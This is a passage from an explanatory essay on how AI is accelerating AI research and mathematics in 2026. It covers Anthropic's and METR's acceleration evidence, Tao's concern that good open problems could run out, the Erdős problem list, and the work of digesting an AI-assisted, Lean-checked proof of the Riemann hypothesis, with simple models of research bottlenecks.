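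The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which runs from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report from September 2026, adds that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5.

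So "leads" means almost the opposite of what it usually means in research, where the leader of a project decides what it is about. Suppose a researcher asks Claude to find out whether adding more chemistry textbooks to the training data makes a model better at biology. If Claude writes the code, runs the experiments and reports the answer, it has led the task, even though the researcher chose the question. The figure is therefore good evidence that Anthropic needs people less for carrying out research, but weak evidence about whether it needs them less for choosing the questions. The ratings also come from Anthropic's own models, and Epoch AI calls its own first ratings on the scale "quite subjective".

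Other evidence from Anthropic fits this reading. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with the company's programming agent from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it.

METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, reached a similar conclusion after studying research at Anthropic for 11 weeks and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and that AI's help accounted for most of the current acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, according to Globaia.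 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up of its own that autumn, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

Outsiders can't fully check these findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

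### Who directed the search for a new enzyme system?

Anthropic also announced that September that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Bacteria use CRISPR to defend themselves against viruses, and biologists have adapted it to edit genes.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (CNN, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, October 2026). Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them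 (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, September 2026).

How much the agents contributed depends on where the idea for the search came from. If people at Anthropic told the agents which kinds of genes to look for, the agents carried out a search that someone else designed. If the Copenhagen team's work had somehow reached the agents, the direction came from Copenhagen. The two groups may also have found the same thing independently, since anyone who searches the same DNA for unusual groups of genes may notice the same ones. In that case the agents deserve credit for recognizing what was interesting, although Anthropic still decided that they should search.

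The best evidence of who directed the discovery would be the full instructions to the agents and a record of why they followed some leads and dropped others, since the enzymes would be the same whoever directed it. Buckmaster's complaint about the Navier–Stokes proof raised the same difficulty, but there Lean could at least confirm that the proof was correct. As of early October, nobody knew what the new enzymes do, so it was too early to say how valuable the discovery was.

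### Is the gap growing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think most tests of whether AI can automate AI research measure the tasks at which it improves fastest. They also expect people and organizations to limit how quickly AI changes society.

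Their main evidence is the experiment with the two rejected papers, which all three helped carry out. It is good evidence of a gap in the summer of 2026. It can't show that the gap is growing, because that would require measuring open-ended research at two or more different times.

By contrast, Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, as judged by another Claude model. However, "open-ended" means something different here. In one of these tasks, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training runs, and Claude took about two hours to find the setting responsible. The request was vague, but anyone could check the solution by seeing whether the crashes stopped. Kapoor and colleagues are concerned with tasks whose results are hard to check even at the end.

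Another of Anthropic's tests comes closer to measuring research taste. The company found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A Claude model given the session's outcome compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It rated the model's answer better in 51% of comparisons for the best model of November 2025, and in 64% for the best of April 2026. Anthropic had picked moments when the researchers chose badly, so these figures don't show that the models had better judgment than the researchers. The increase is still some evidence that models are getting better at choosing what to try next. Anthropic suggests that taste may be one more ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires.

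The best reply to Kapoor and colleagues is Anthropic's argument that AI research could speed up greatly even if models never acquire good taste. New ideas on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it, and Claude is good at this kind of work. By Anthropic's account, choosing directions makes up less than a tenth of the work.

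A formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law shows how much depends on that fraction. If people do a share d of the work at their old speed and AI does the rest s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (d + (1 − d)/s).

With d at 5% and s at 100, research goes about 17 times as fast. With d at 50%, it goes only about twice as fast, and better AI cannot push it past that while people still do half the work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's report as a sign that no clear bottleneck prevents further acceleration.

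But d might not stay small. If agents run a hundred times as many experiments, people will have a hundred times as many results to judge, unless they also leave the judging to AI. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with the code Claude writes. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended and how much consists of improving scores on well-defined goals. The two sides would need to find this out to settle their disagreement.

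The reply is weaker for other sciences, where people can't replace most of the slow steps with a program and a score. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They think researchers should ask whether testing could be faster too, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations. A good enough simulation would give AI a quick check to learn from. But somebody would first have to test the simulation by comparing its predictions with what happens to patients, and that takes trials.

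## Whether good questions could run out

In mathematics, AI may answer questions faster than anyone can find good ones, whereas in medicine slow trials limit how fast it can answer them. On September 8, 2026, the day OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warned that good open problems could become scarce because solvers were using them up "in a non-renewable fashion".

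### Tao's argument

Tao first separates good problems from problems in general. Anyone can produce endless open problems, such as finding the (10^10^10)th digit of π. But good problems could still run out, just as a country surrounded by ocean can run out of drinking water. Most problems show no sign of leading to insights or connecting to other questions, or they are too easy or too hopeless for anyone to learn from trying them.

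AI uses up good problems quickly and makes new ones harder to find. A good problem usually lies slightly beyond the reach of known methods, and mathematicians locate that boundary by noticing which problems they can't solve. Suppose a field has ten open problems. Over a few years, students solve seven with standard methods, but nobody can solve the other three. Those three show where the field needs a new idea. If an AI solves all ten in a weekend, nobody learns which three needed one. There must be problems that AI can't solve either, but Tao sees no clear line between those and the ones it can, partly because the technology changes so fast and partly because AI companies don't publish their failures or explain how they reached their solutions.

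An answer without an explanation may also teach very little. Weinreich (2026) notes in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* that the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is easy to verify by hand, but that it is much harder to see where it came from. Written proofs can also leave this unclear. Huiberts (2026) argues in *This is normal bad work* that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known, and that OpenAI neglected this duty in its October papers.

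Finally, if promising problems are now the scarce resource, sharing one is risky. Tao points out that a rumor that somebody is working on a problem can set off a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project has reached its full potential. OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes began after such a rumor. Mathematicians may respond by keeping their best ideas to themselves, which would prevent others from developing those ideas into further questions. Tristan Buckmaster, whose work was behind the rumor, is particularly worried about younger researchers. *Mathematics is a subject for the young* (Buckmaster, 2026) calls on the profession to protect the ideas of graduate students and postdocs.

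### Asking for more than an answer

One proposed remedy is to mark some open problems "analysis-required". Solving such a problem would require explaining what can be learned from the answer, even if the answer came with a Lean proof. For the unit distance problem, this might have included Sawin's explanation of why the obvious ways to extend Erdős's grid fail.

A label can't stop a company from announcing a solution without an analysis, and no program can reliably check whether an analysis is good. The label could still have some effect if prize committees, journals and the people who maintain lists of problems respected it, because AI companies want the recognition. Tao had made a similar suggestion on September 5, that the companies race to announce a new mathematical insight instead of a solution. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, wants mathematicians to get academic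 credit for "motivated explanations", comparable to the credit they have had for new proofs.

The label would not necessarily reserve any work for people. Tao published an explanation of the Jacobian counterexample, but Weinreich objects that Tao was reporting thoughts he had obtained from an AI. This is less of a problem for Tao's argument about scarcity, since an insight can lead to new questions whether a person or an AI had it first.

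### Mathematics can't run out of truths

An obvious reply to Tao is that mathematics is infinite. People who make this reply often cite Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931. It is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of proof that a computer could check. If a formal system never proves a contradiction and can handle basic arithmetic, there is a statement about whole numbers that it can neither prove nor disprove.

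Gödel built a statement G that amounts to "this system has no proof of G". If the system proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, which would contradict G. A consistent system therefore has no proof of G, so G is true. J. Barkley Rosser later adjusted the statement so that a consistent system can't disprove it either. You can add G as a new axiom, but the larger system then has a true statement of its own that it can't prove, and so on forever.

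So no fixed list of axioms will ever settle every question about whole numbers, and neither will a machine that works from one. But the theorem doesn't show that any of the unsettled questions are interesting. Gödel designed G to be unprovable, and few people would otherwise care about it. Some natural questions are also beyond the usual axioms. The best known is whether there is an infinite set larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. We can't tell from Gödel's theorem how many more there are. The theorem doesn't give people an advantage over machines, because a person who reasons from the same axioms can't settle these questions either. Gödel showed that the ocean of questions in Tao's analogy is bottomless, which nobody had doubted, but the concern was a shortage of good questions, which are the drinking water.

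In his October lecture slides, *Math 2.0* (2026), Tao says that most problems at the current frontier remain unsolved even after massive computing, and that the frontier will always keep expanding. This is consistent with the September warning, because people can struggle to tell which problems are worth their time even when plenty remain unsolved. But it suggests that many problems are still hard for AI.

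### A stock of 1,000 problems

A simple model shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose there are 1,000 good open problems, people find a new ones each year, AI and people together solve s a year, and each solution leads on average to r further good problems. Then

yearly change in the stock = a − s + r × s.

The numbers here are invented. With a = 50 and s = 400, if solutions raise no new problems, the stock of problems shrinks by 350 a year and is gone in just under three years. It holds steady only if each solution raises an average of r = 1 − a/s = 0.875 new problems.

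| New good problems per solution (r) | Yearly change | How long 1,000 problems last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −350 | 2.9 years |
| 0.5 | −150 | 6.7 years |
| 0.75 | −50 | 20 years |
| 0.875 | 0 | Indefinitely |
| 1 | +50 | The stock grows |

Secrecy hardly affects when the stock of problems runs out. Even if people stopped finding new problems and solutions led to none, the stock would last 2.5 years instead of 2.9. Secrecy matters more afterwards, when research continues but AI can solve problems only as fast as new ones appear. That rate is a/(1 − r) a year, where a is the number of new problems people find each year and r is the average number each solution leads to. If r is 0.5, AI can solve 100 problems a year when people find 50, and 50 a year when they find 25.

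The faster AI solves problems, the higher r has to be. At 4,000 solutions a year, r would have to be 0.9875, so each answer would need to lead to almost one new problem on average. The count by djbinder gives some idea of the real pace. If solvers kept resolving 32 of the most-discussed problems every six months, the other 68 would last about 13 months. Those may be harder than the ones already resolved, though AI is also improving. The count is weak evidence about the supply of new problems, because a new problem takes time to get enough mentions to make the list.

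Nobody has measured r, and the evidence from individual cases is mixed. The unit distance result led people to the sum-product counterexample within about a week, and left open how large the exponent can be. The Jacobian counterexample left the two-dimensional case open, and Weinreich reports that tens of sequel papers followed it within a week, many written with a lot of help from AI. However, a sequel paper doesn't always pose a good new problem, and these results were unusually famous. A typical result among the hundreds OpenAI released in October probably leads to much less.

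Big theories may have the highest r. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, Calegari (2026) writes that OpenAI's October papers made very little progress on the central problems of the Langlands program. Calegari argues that even solving the whole program would not have "solved number theory", any more than the periodic table solved chemistry. The table's gaps led chemists to look for the missing elements, and physicists later had to explain why the table has the shape it does.

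An answer can also put people off a subject. Early in his career, William Thurston quickly proved a string of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. He was much less successful at explaining the ideas behind them. According to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* (2026), other mathematicians then left and the field died out. The theorems were correct, and there were presumably more questions to ask about foliations, but few people stayed to ask them. So r depends on how solvers present their results as well as on the mathematics.

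Whether good questions run out also depends on how long new ones take to appear. Euler's formula led to far more than one good question, but this took most of a century. If new questions arrive five years after each answer, a stock that lasts 2.9 years will run out first, even with r above 1.

The model changes if machines pose problems too. With r at 0, they would have to supply 350 good ones a year to keep the stock steady. Fajtlowicz marked five of the 92 Graffiti conjectures he received as interesting, so finding 350 at that rate would take about 6,400 candidates. One person reading at his speed could get through those in about 35 hours. Reading time is therefore a smaller obstacle than quality, since a conjecture that an expert finds interesting after a few seconds may still lead nowhere. If machines learn to pose fruitful problems, the supply can grow with computing power, as the rate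 of solving already does, and Tao's shortage need not happen.

### Outracing the fireball

Another reply relies on history. In his 2014 book *How Not to Be Wrong*, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that computers had already taken over many calculations that once counted as research. Mathematicians stopped thinking of those calculations as mathematics and moved on to work that computers couldn't yet do. Ellenberg expected that if machines took over much of today's research, mathematicians would reclassify that as computation too.

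Many mathematicians still think this way. Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, told reporters that people would come up with new theories while AI handled some of the technical details, and that people would redefine "technical detail" as AI got stronger. Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, in a report that Tao quotes in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (2026), says human expertise "will remain essential" for tasks that include identifying promising questions.

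The record so far is weak evidence about the future, because it would look the same until the day AI caught up with people. Railways took over long-distance haulage in the nineteenth century, but towns still needed plenty of horses to carry goods to and from the stations until trucks could do that too. Earlier mathematical software did particular jobs, such as multiplication or algebra, so it was clear what was left for people. Tao argues that with AI, nobody can now see such a boundary.

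Jacob Tsimerman, who also won a Fields Medal in 2026 and then left for OpenAI, thinks the pattern suggests the opposite. He told Understanding AI that people first said a machine that could talk would never do mathematics, and then said a machine that could do contest problems would never do research. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI was more cautious that summer. He thought AI might or might not hit a ceiling before it could produce really new theories, and that the evidence fitted both possibilities.

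Ellenberg made an exception for machines that completely surpass people's mental powers, and people now disagree about whether AI will do that. His history shows that mathematicians are willing to change what they count as mathematics. But each time they moved on, they needed new questions that machines couldn't answer, and Tao worries that such questions are becoming harder to find.

### What happened to the Erdős problems

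Thomas Bloom's list of Erdős problems is the nearest thing to a real test of whether good questions could run out, because anyone can watch the number of unsolved problems change. Erdős died in 1996, so the list grows only when Bloom adds old problems he had not yet catalogued. Bloom started it in early 2023 for personal use, with a couple of hundred problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), he hoped that modern methods would clear away the obscure problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". On this view, solving problems quickly is useful because it shows which ones are hard.

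The site got a comment section in August 2025, and a community formed. That November, Wouter van Doorn, who worked in customer service and had almost finished a master's degree in mathematics years earlier, posted a partial answer to one problem. Tao commented that he thought he had found a flaw, but van Doorn persuaded him that the argument was right, and the two later collaborated.

In December, Kevin Barreto and his friend Liam Price began giving batches of the problems to GPT-5.2. It made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they made the problems sound easier than they were. On Christmas morning they announced their first success, but Erdős had already solved that problem in 1977. By January 4 they had a solution that nobody could find in the literature. Until May, to Bloom's surprise, hobbyists and undergraduates using public models produced most of the new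 results, even though several AI companies were working on the list.

By August 2026, the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, so AI had not exhausted the list. The effect on the people working on them was mixed. Noga Alon, who had solved a few dozen Erdős problems, gave up on them because "there is no point anymore". Tao stepped away from the community to get other work done. Bloom complained about AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human had read or would read. Van Doorn was enjoying himself. He credited AI with most of the ideas in his recent papers, but said his own final proofs were simpler and more general than ChatGPT's. People now wrote to him suggesting problems to work on together.

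Tao's argument predicts losses like Alon's departure, because experts who stop working on a subject also stop noticing new questions in it. But at least one person close to the list, Bloom, went on to do new work because of an AI solution. He was one of the four mathematicians who found the sum-product counterexample.

The list also became a target because it was public, which gives mathematicians a reason to keep their problems private. Some still share them. Colbrook (2026), in *AIM*, announced a new public collection of open problems in applied mathematics on October 2, with the motivation and references for each, and invited students and early-career researchers in particular to work on them. Nobody can count the problems that mathematicians keep to themselves, so it is hard to know how many others have stopped sharing.

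## Whether progress has to wait for human understanding

How much waiting for people to understand results slows research depends on how long that takes and whether machines can continue without them.

### More proofs than people can digest

In *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, a talk at Stanford in May 2026, Tao argued that mathematics is moving from scarce proofs to abundant ones. Finding a proof, checking it and digesting it used to be about equally hard, and someone who had spent months finding a proof usually understood it by the end. AI has made finding and checking much faster, but Tao saw no such change in digestion. Panidapu, a student who attended the symposium, quotes him in *A New Consciousness of Mathematics* as calling digestion "subjective and human-paced". Tao named the result "proof indigestion" and suggested testing whether a proof is finished by asking whether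 anyone can give a talk about it and answer the audience's questions.

One of his examples was a ten-page solution to an Erdős problem by Liam Price and GPT. A key step was Mertens's theorem, a nineteenth-century result about prime numbers. A mathematician would have cited the theorem in three words, but GPT proved it from scratch without naming it, so a reader could easily mistake a standard ingredient for one of the main ideas. Klowden and Tao call proofs like this "odorless", meaning that they are correct but lack the usual hints about which parts are routine and which are new. By May, the Erdős site had a backlog of about 20 AI-assisted solutions whose authors said they had no time to check or explain them.

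OpenAI's October papers created the same problem on a larger scale. Hadari and Koberda write that the papers arrived much faster than mathematicians could process them, although many contained sophisticated explanations and unexpected connections. Mathematicians responded by organizing seminars and writing their own accounts of individual results. Hadari and Koberda also ask what mathematicians gained when Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. The certification gave mathematicians good grounds for accepting the theorem, but they would need to do more work to explain why the argument holds, which of its ideas matter and where else those ideas might lead.

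Tao fears that abundant proofs could slow this work, because mathematicians get credit for being first. If an AI produces a million lines of messy but correct code for a major theorem, people have less reason to write a clean version. He compares AI to fast cars on streets that weren't designed for them, where better cars can make traffic worse. Sanderson's proposal to give academic credit for good explanations would restore some of that incentive.

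### The first twelve days of the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis is a hard test of whether people can digest a proof, meaning understand it and explain it clearly. Levent Alpöge released the proof on November 20 as code with a four-page note. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, reports that Alpöge had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument. Also on November 20, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new AI-assisted results by how digested they were. The most digested was a readable proof that an ideal, frictionless fluid can break down with no outside force acting on it. A similar proof for the Navier–Stokes equations came second, because its strategy was clear but somebody still had to write it up properly, and the Riemann proof came last.

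*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the proof into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The estimate is that, in certain long ranges of x that occur arbitrarily far out, a weighted sum over the primes up to x never exceeds its expected value by more than roughly √x. Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to the difference between the sum and its expected value, and the wave grows faster the further right the zero lies. A zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave of about x^0.6, which is already a hundred times √x when x is 10²⁰. The first well-understood step shows that such a wave would make the difference exceed this bound somewhere in those ranges, so no zeros can lie to the right of ½. The second uses symmetry to exclude zeros on the left.

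Within a day of the release, Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, had written a 164-page guide with Claude, Codex and Gemini. A day later it was 265 pages long. The guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), derives the hypothesis from a main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen statements in classical language, none of which it proves outright. On December 2, Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, but it also leaves out the proof of a crucial arithmetic bound. So these accounts explain how the theorem follows from the hard estimate, but not fully why the estimate holds.

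On November 25, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of the code that was about 76,000 lines long, down from 17 million. Much of the original length had little to do with the difficulty of the mathematics. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge put the length of a written version at about 60,000 pages, after admitting that his earlier figure of more than 250,000 was a joke. He also thought most of it was probably unnecessary.

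Three mathematicians, including Will Sawin, have proposed writing a readable proof as a Polymath project, in which anyone can contribute online. In his May talk, Tao said there had been about fifteen such projects, and that they were usually better at improving an existing proof than at finding a new one. The best known started from Yitang Zhang's theorem that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other, and reduced that number to 246 in about a year. The projects gradually stopped, partly because somebody had to moderate hundreds of comments by hand.

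All this is quick by historical standards. After Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, other mathematicians took years to write full accounts of it. AI helped with much of the November work, so human speed no longer limits the work of understanding new results as much as it did in May, though people still have to read what AI helps them write. But the Riemann hypothesis attracted experts because it was the most famous problem in mathematics, and most of the October results don't have nearly as many volunteers.

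### How much a slow stage costs

Amdahl's law applies to a single mathematical project as well as to an AI company's research. If p is the machines' share of the work and s is how many times faster they do it, the overall speed-up is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 75 for proving and checking a theorem and 25 for digesting it. If proving and checking become 100 times faster, they take three-quarters of a day, and the project takes 25.75 days, which is about 3.9 times as fast. Even if proving and checking were instant, digesting the theorem would still take 25 days, so the project would be only four times as fast.

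A factor of 100 is plausible. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a five-year project to formalize Fermat's last theorem. According to Fukui, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had written a formal proof in eleven days, which is about 170 times faster. The two jobs differed, because Buzzard also wanted to build up material that others could use.

Backlogs appear when people have many projects to digest. At 25 days each, OpenAI's 372 October problems would take one mathematician about 37 working years to digest. If AI companies released a batch like that every month, about 450 people would have to work full time to keep up. That is possible in a profession with many thousands of members, but it isn't obvious that 450 of them would want to do this, or that most of the results would deserve the effort. People could also digest only the most important results.

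Economists use similar models to ask whether AI will make the whole economy grow much faster. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treat production, including the production of ideas, as a combination of many tasks. If doing more of one task can't easily make up for doing less of another, growth depends on the tasks that are essential but hard to improve. Farming, for example, has become much more productive, but it has shrunk to a small part of rich economies, so further improvements there add little to total growth.

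A formula of the kind they use shows what Amdahl's law takes for granted. Let σ measure how easily extra proofs can make up for missing understanding. Then

S = ((1 − p) + p × sʳ)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ.

Setting σ to ½ makes r equal to −1, which gives Amdahl's law again. The table keeps p at 75%. (At σ = 1 the formula needs a limit, which is sᵖ.)

| σ | Speed-up if proving and checking become 100 times faster | Highest possible speed-up |
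|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 18 | 256 |
| 1 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 60 | No limit |

So the fourfold limit depends heavily on an assumption about σ, which is hard to measure. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the corresponding number for computing power and researchers' labor, using data from four AI companies. One version of their model gave an estimate above 1, which means that either can largely replace the other. Another version, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, gave an estimate below 1. Companies at least count their computers and staff, and economists still can't settle the question for them, so a firm number for proofs and understanding is unlikely. A more useful question is whether anyone can make progress with a proof that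 nobody has understood.

### Building on proofs that nobody has read

You can use a theorem without ever seeing its proof. In 1984, Guy Robin showed that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement about ordinary division: for every whole number n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than

1.781 × n × ln(ln n),

where 1.781 is a rounded constant. For 5,040 itself the sum is 19,344, which is just above the limit of about 19,240. For 10,080 it is 39,312, just below the limit of about 39,880. Soon after the November release, Andrew Sutherland of MIT connected the proof to formal versions of this equivalence and a similar one. That established facts about divisors for all n, and nobody had to know how the proof of the Riemann hypothesis worked.

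Mathematicians relied on unread proofs long before AI. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups, and many later theorems rely on it. Fukui notes that about a hundred authors wrote the proof in hundreds of articles, and that no referee ever read the whole of it. The project's leaders announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but one case remained open until 2004, and its proof took more than 1,200 pages. Gaps like this made it risky to rely on unread proofs. Formal proofs remove most of that risk, so there is less reason to wait until somebody has read them.

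A proof's methods may be harder to reuse. The hard estimate in the Riemann proof relies on a chain of about √x theta lifts, each turning one highly symmetrical function into another. Fukui argues that nobody can apply this idea to the next problem until someone understands why it works, because "methods only travel through minds". He calls the gap between what has been proved and what people understand an "understanding debt".

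The minds may not have to be human. OpenAI's model used Roman Sauer's favorite trick on two very different problems, so machines can already carry a method from one problem to another. Sauer had published the trick for people to understand, though. A machine's own unread proof is harder to learn from, and Sernau's rewrite is the best evidence that machines can learn from one. Shortening an argument so drastically would be difficult without working out which parts matter. But people took part in the rewriting, and the result proved the same theorems rather than a new one.

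You could test this more directly by asking a model to extend the November proof, which covers the zeta function and a family of related functions. Mathematicians expect the same pattern for wider families. The model would try to prove one of those cases with access to the code and again without it, and would see nothing people have written about the proof. If the code helped by more than supplying finished theorems to quote, the model would have learned a method from a proof without any human explanation.

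Tidy proofs are useful to machines too. Tao has seen AI agents repeatedly prove the same fact in a formal library when one general lemma would have covered every case. This repetition makes the library harder to search and build on. Tidying proofs could therefore be necessary for progress even if no people were involved, but machines might then do it themselves.

A human field can still lose something when a problem is solved in a way people don't yet understand. On September 3, a few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao warned that an AI solution of the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of further advances. He explained that most of the value would come from the mathematics people developed on the way. A solution would hardly change weather forecasting, because engineers and meteorologists already know how well their simulations work. Within eleven weeks, though, Alpöge,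 Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had used AI to write the readable proof about frictionless fluids that Tao ranked first. An AI solution had not stopped people who already knew the subject from continuing to work on it.

### Tasks that may still need a person

If machines can build on each other's proofs, the slowest human tasks may be the ones at the beginning and end of a project. One is checking that a formal statement matches what people meant. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof, which Buzzard published eight days before the Riemann proof was released. One is whether the theorem written in Lean means the same as the theorem in ordinary language. The other three are about the code: does it compile, does it really prove that theorem, and does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?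 Programs can mostly handle the questions about the code, but whether the meanings match depends on what people intended.

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis nearly contained a silly mistake. The zeta function has no value at 1, where it becomes infinite, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. Mathlib's definition therefore assigned a number at 1 that nobody had deliberately chosen. If it had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero off the center line, and the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to Riemann's question. Two mathematicians worked out that the number was about −0.98, and the current statement excludes the point anyway. People had done all this well before Alpöge's proof existed, so checking the statement delayed its acceptance by only a day.

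Some results also come with a written proof, and people may assume that Lean has checked it. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't match the written one. Checking the Lean proof therefore doesn't show that the written proof is right.

People may also have to judge whether a result is relevant to what they want. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians already wanted to know the answer, but it is harder when a machine produces thousands of theorems on questions nobody had asked. An engineer who applies a theorem about an idealized fluid also has to judge whether the water in a real pipe is close enough to the ideal. Fukui makes a similar point about medicine: a machine can rerun an analysis, but the analysis may rest on a measurement that didn't capture what doctors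 cared about. A better AI could help with these judgments and perhaps make many of them, so people may be needed for them only temporarily.

Responsibility is different because it depends on whom others are willing to hold to account. Klowden and Tao ask who should answer for errors in an AI's work, and note that this person may not be the one who deserves credit for the insight. The American Mathematical Society's guidelines make authors primarily responsible for correctness. Someone can accept responsibility for a proof without understanding it, much as a hospital can answer for a scanner whose software none of its doctors could write. They need good reasons to trust the proof, and Lean provides many of them if the proof is formal.

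None of these tasks requires anyone to follow the whole proof. If they took two days out of the original 100 and machines sped up everything else, the maximum speedup would be fiftyfold instead of fourfold. Two days is optimistic for some results, though. The Riemann hypothesis has a short statement in terms that mathematicians have used for generations, but if a machine invented a theory with hundreds of new definitions, people would have to learn the theory before they could tell whether its main theorem meant anything to them. Understanding the statement would then be most of the work of digesting the result.

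### Whether people could keep up

Venkatesh gives a small example of how differently people and machines can think about the same problem. The problem is to find all positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stays the same once n is large enough. The only solution is a = b = 1. With a = 2 and b = 3, for example, 7 divides both 2ⁿ + 3 and 3ⁿ + 2 when n is 5, 11, 17 and so on, but neither when n is 6, 12, 18 and so on, so the greatest common divisor never becomes constant.

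Venkatesh followed a habit common among number theorists and used clock arithmetic with a prime number of hours, taking one prime at a time. He found that primes dividing ab + 1 cause trouble. He could exclude all of them except 2, which needed a separate argument. Google DeepMind's program AlphaProof instead started with a clock of ab + 1 hours, which is the 7 in the example. In effect, this handles all the troublesome primes at once, and the rest of the proof is short.

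A trained number theorist can easily translate between the two solutions, but Venkatesh thinks the difference matters because it suggests that mathematicians favor prime clocks partly for psychological reasons. On a 7-hour clock, you can divide by anything except zero, as in school algebra. On a 6-hour clock, 2 × 3 is a full turn, which counts as zero, so division doesn't always work and habits from school algebra can mislead you. AlphaProof didn't form those habits in school, so it may have no reason to prefer primes.

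His other example is harder to translate. The definition of a group usually consists of several rules, but William McCune used a program called OTTER to prove that this one is enough:

x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u.

Here the dot combines two moves and ⁻¹ undoes one. You can check in a minute that every group obeys the rule, because moves cancel with their opposites until only u is left. It is much harder to show that this one equation forces all the usual rules. The machine's proof takes about thirty lines, and the second is

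x · ((((y · y⁻¹) · (z · u)⁻¹) · (v · v⁻¹)) · (z · x))⁻¹ = u.

Venkatesh invites readers to work out how the first line leads to the second. Splitting each step into smaller, easier ones would make the proof unmanageably long. Even someone who checked every step might finish without knowing why one rule is enough.

Boaz Barak, writing on Windows on Theory, is optimistic that people can keep up. Human brains have hardly changed since people lived in caves, yet universities routinely teach quantum mechanics to undergraduates. Barak credits abstraction, which compresses much earlier work into a few ideas, and expects AI to make its findings understandable to us in the same way. People might not follow every step, just as they don't check a computer's multiplication of two large numbers by hand.

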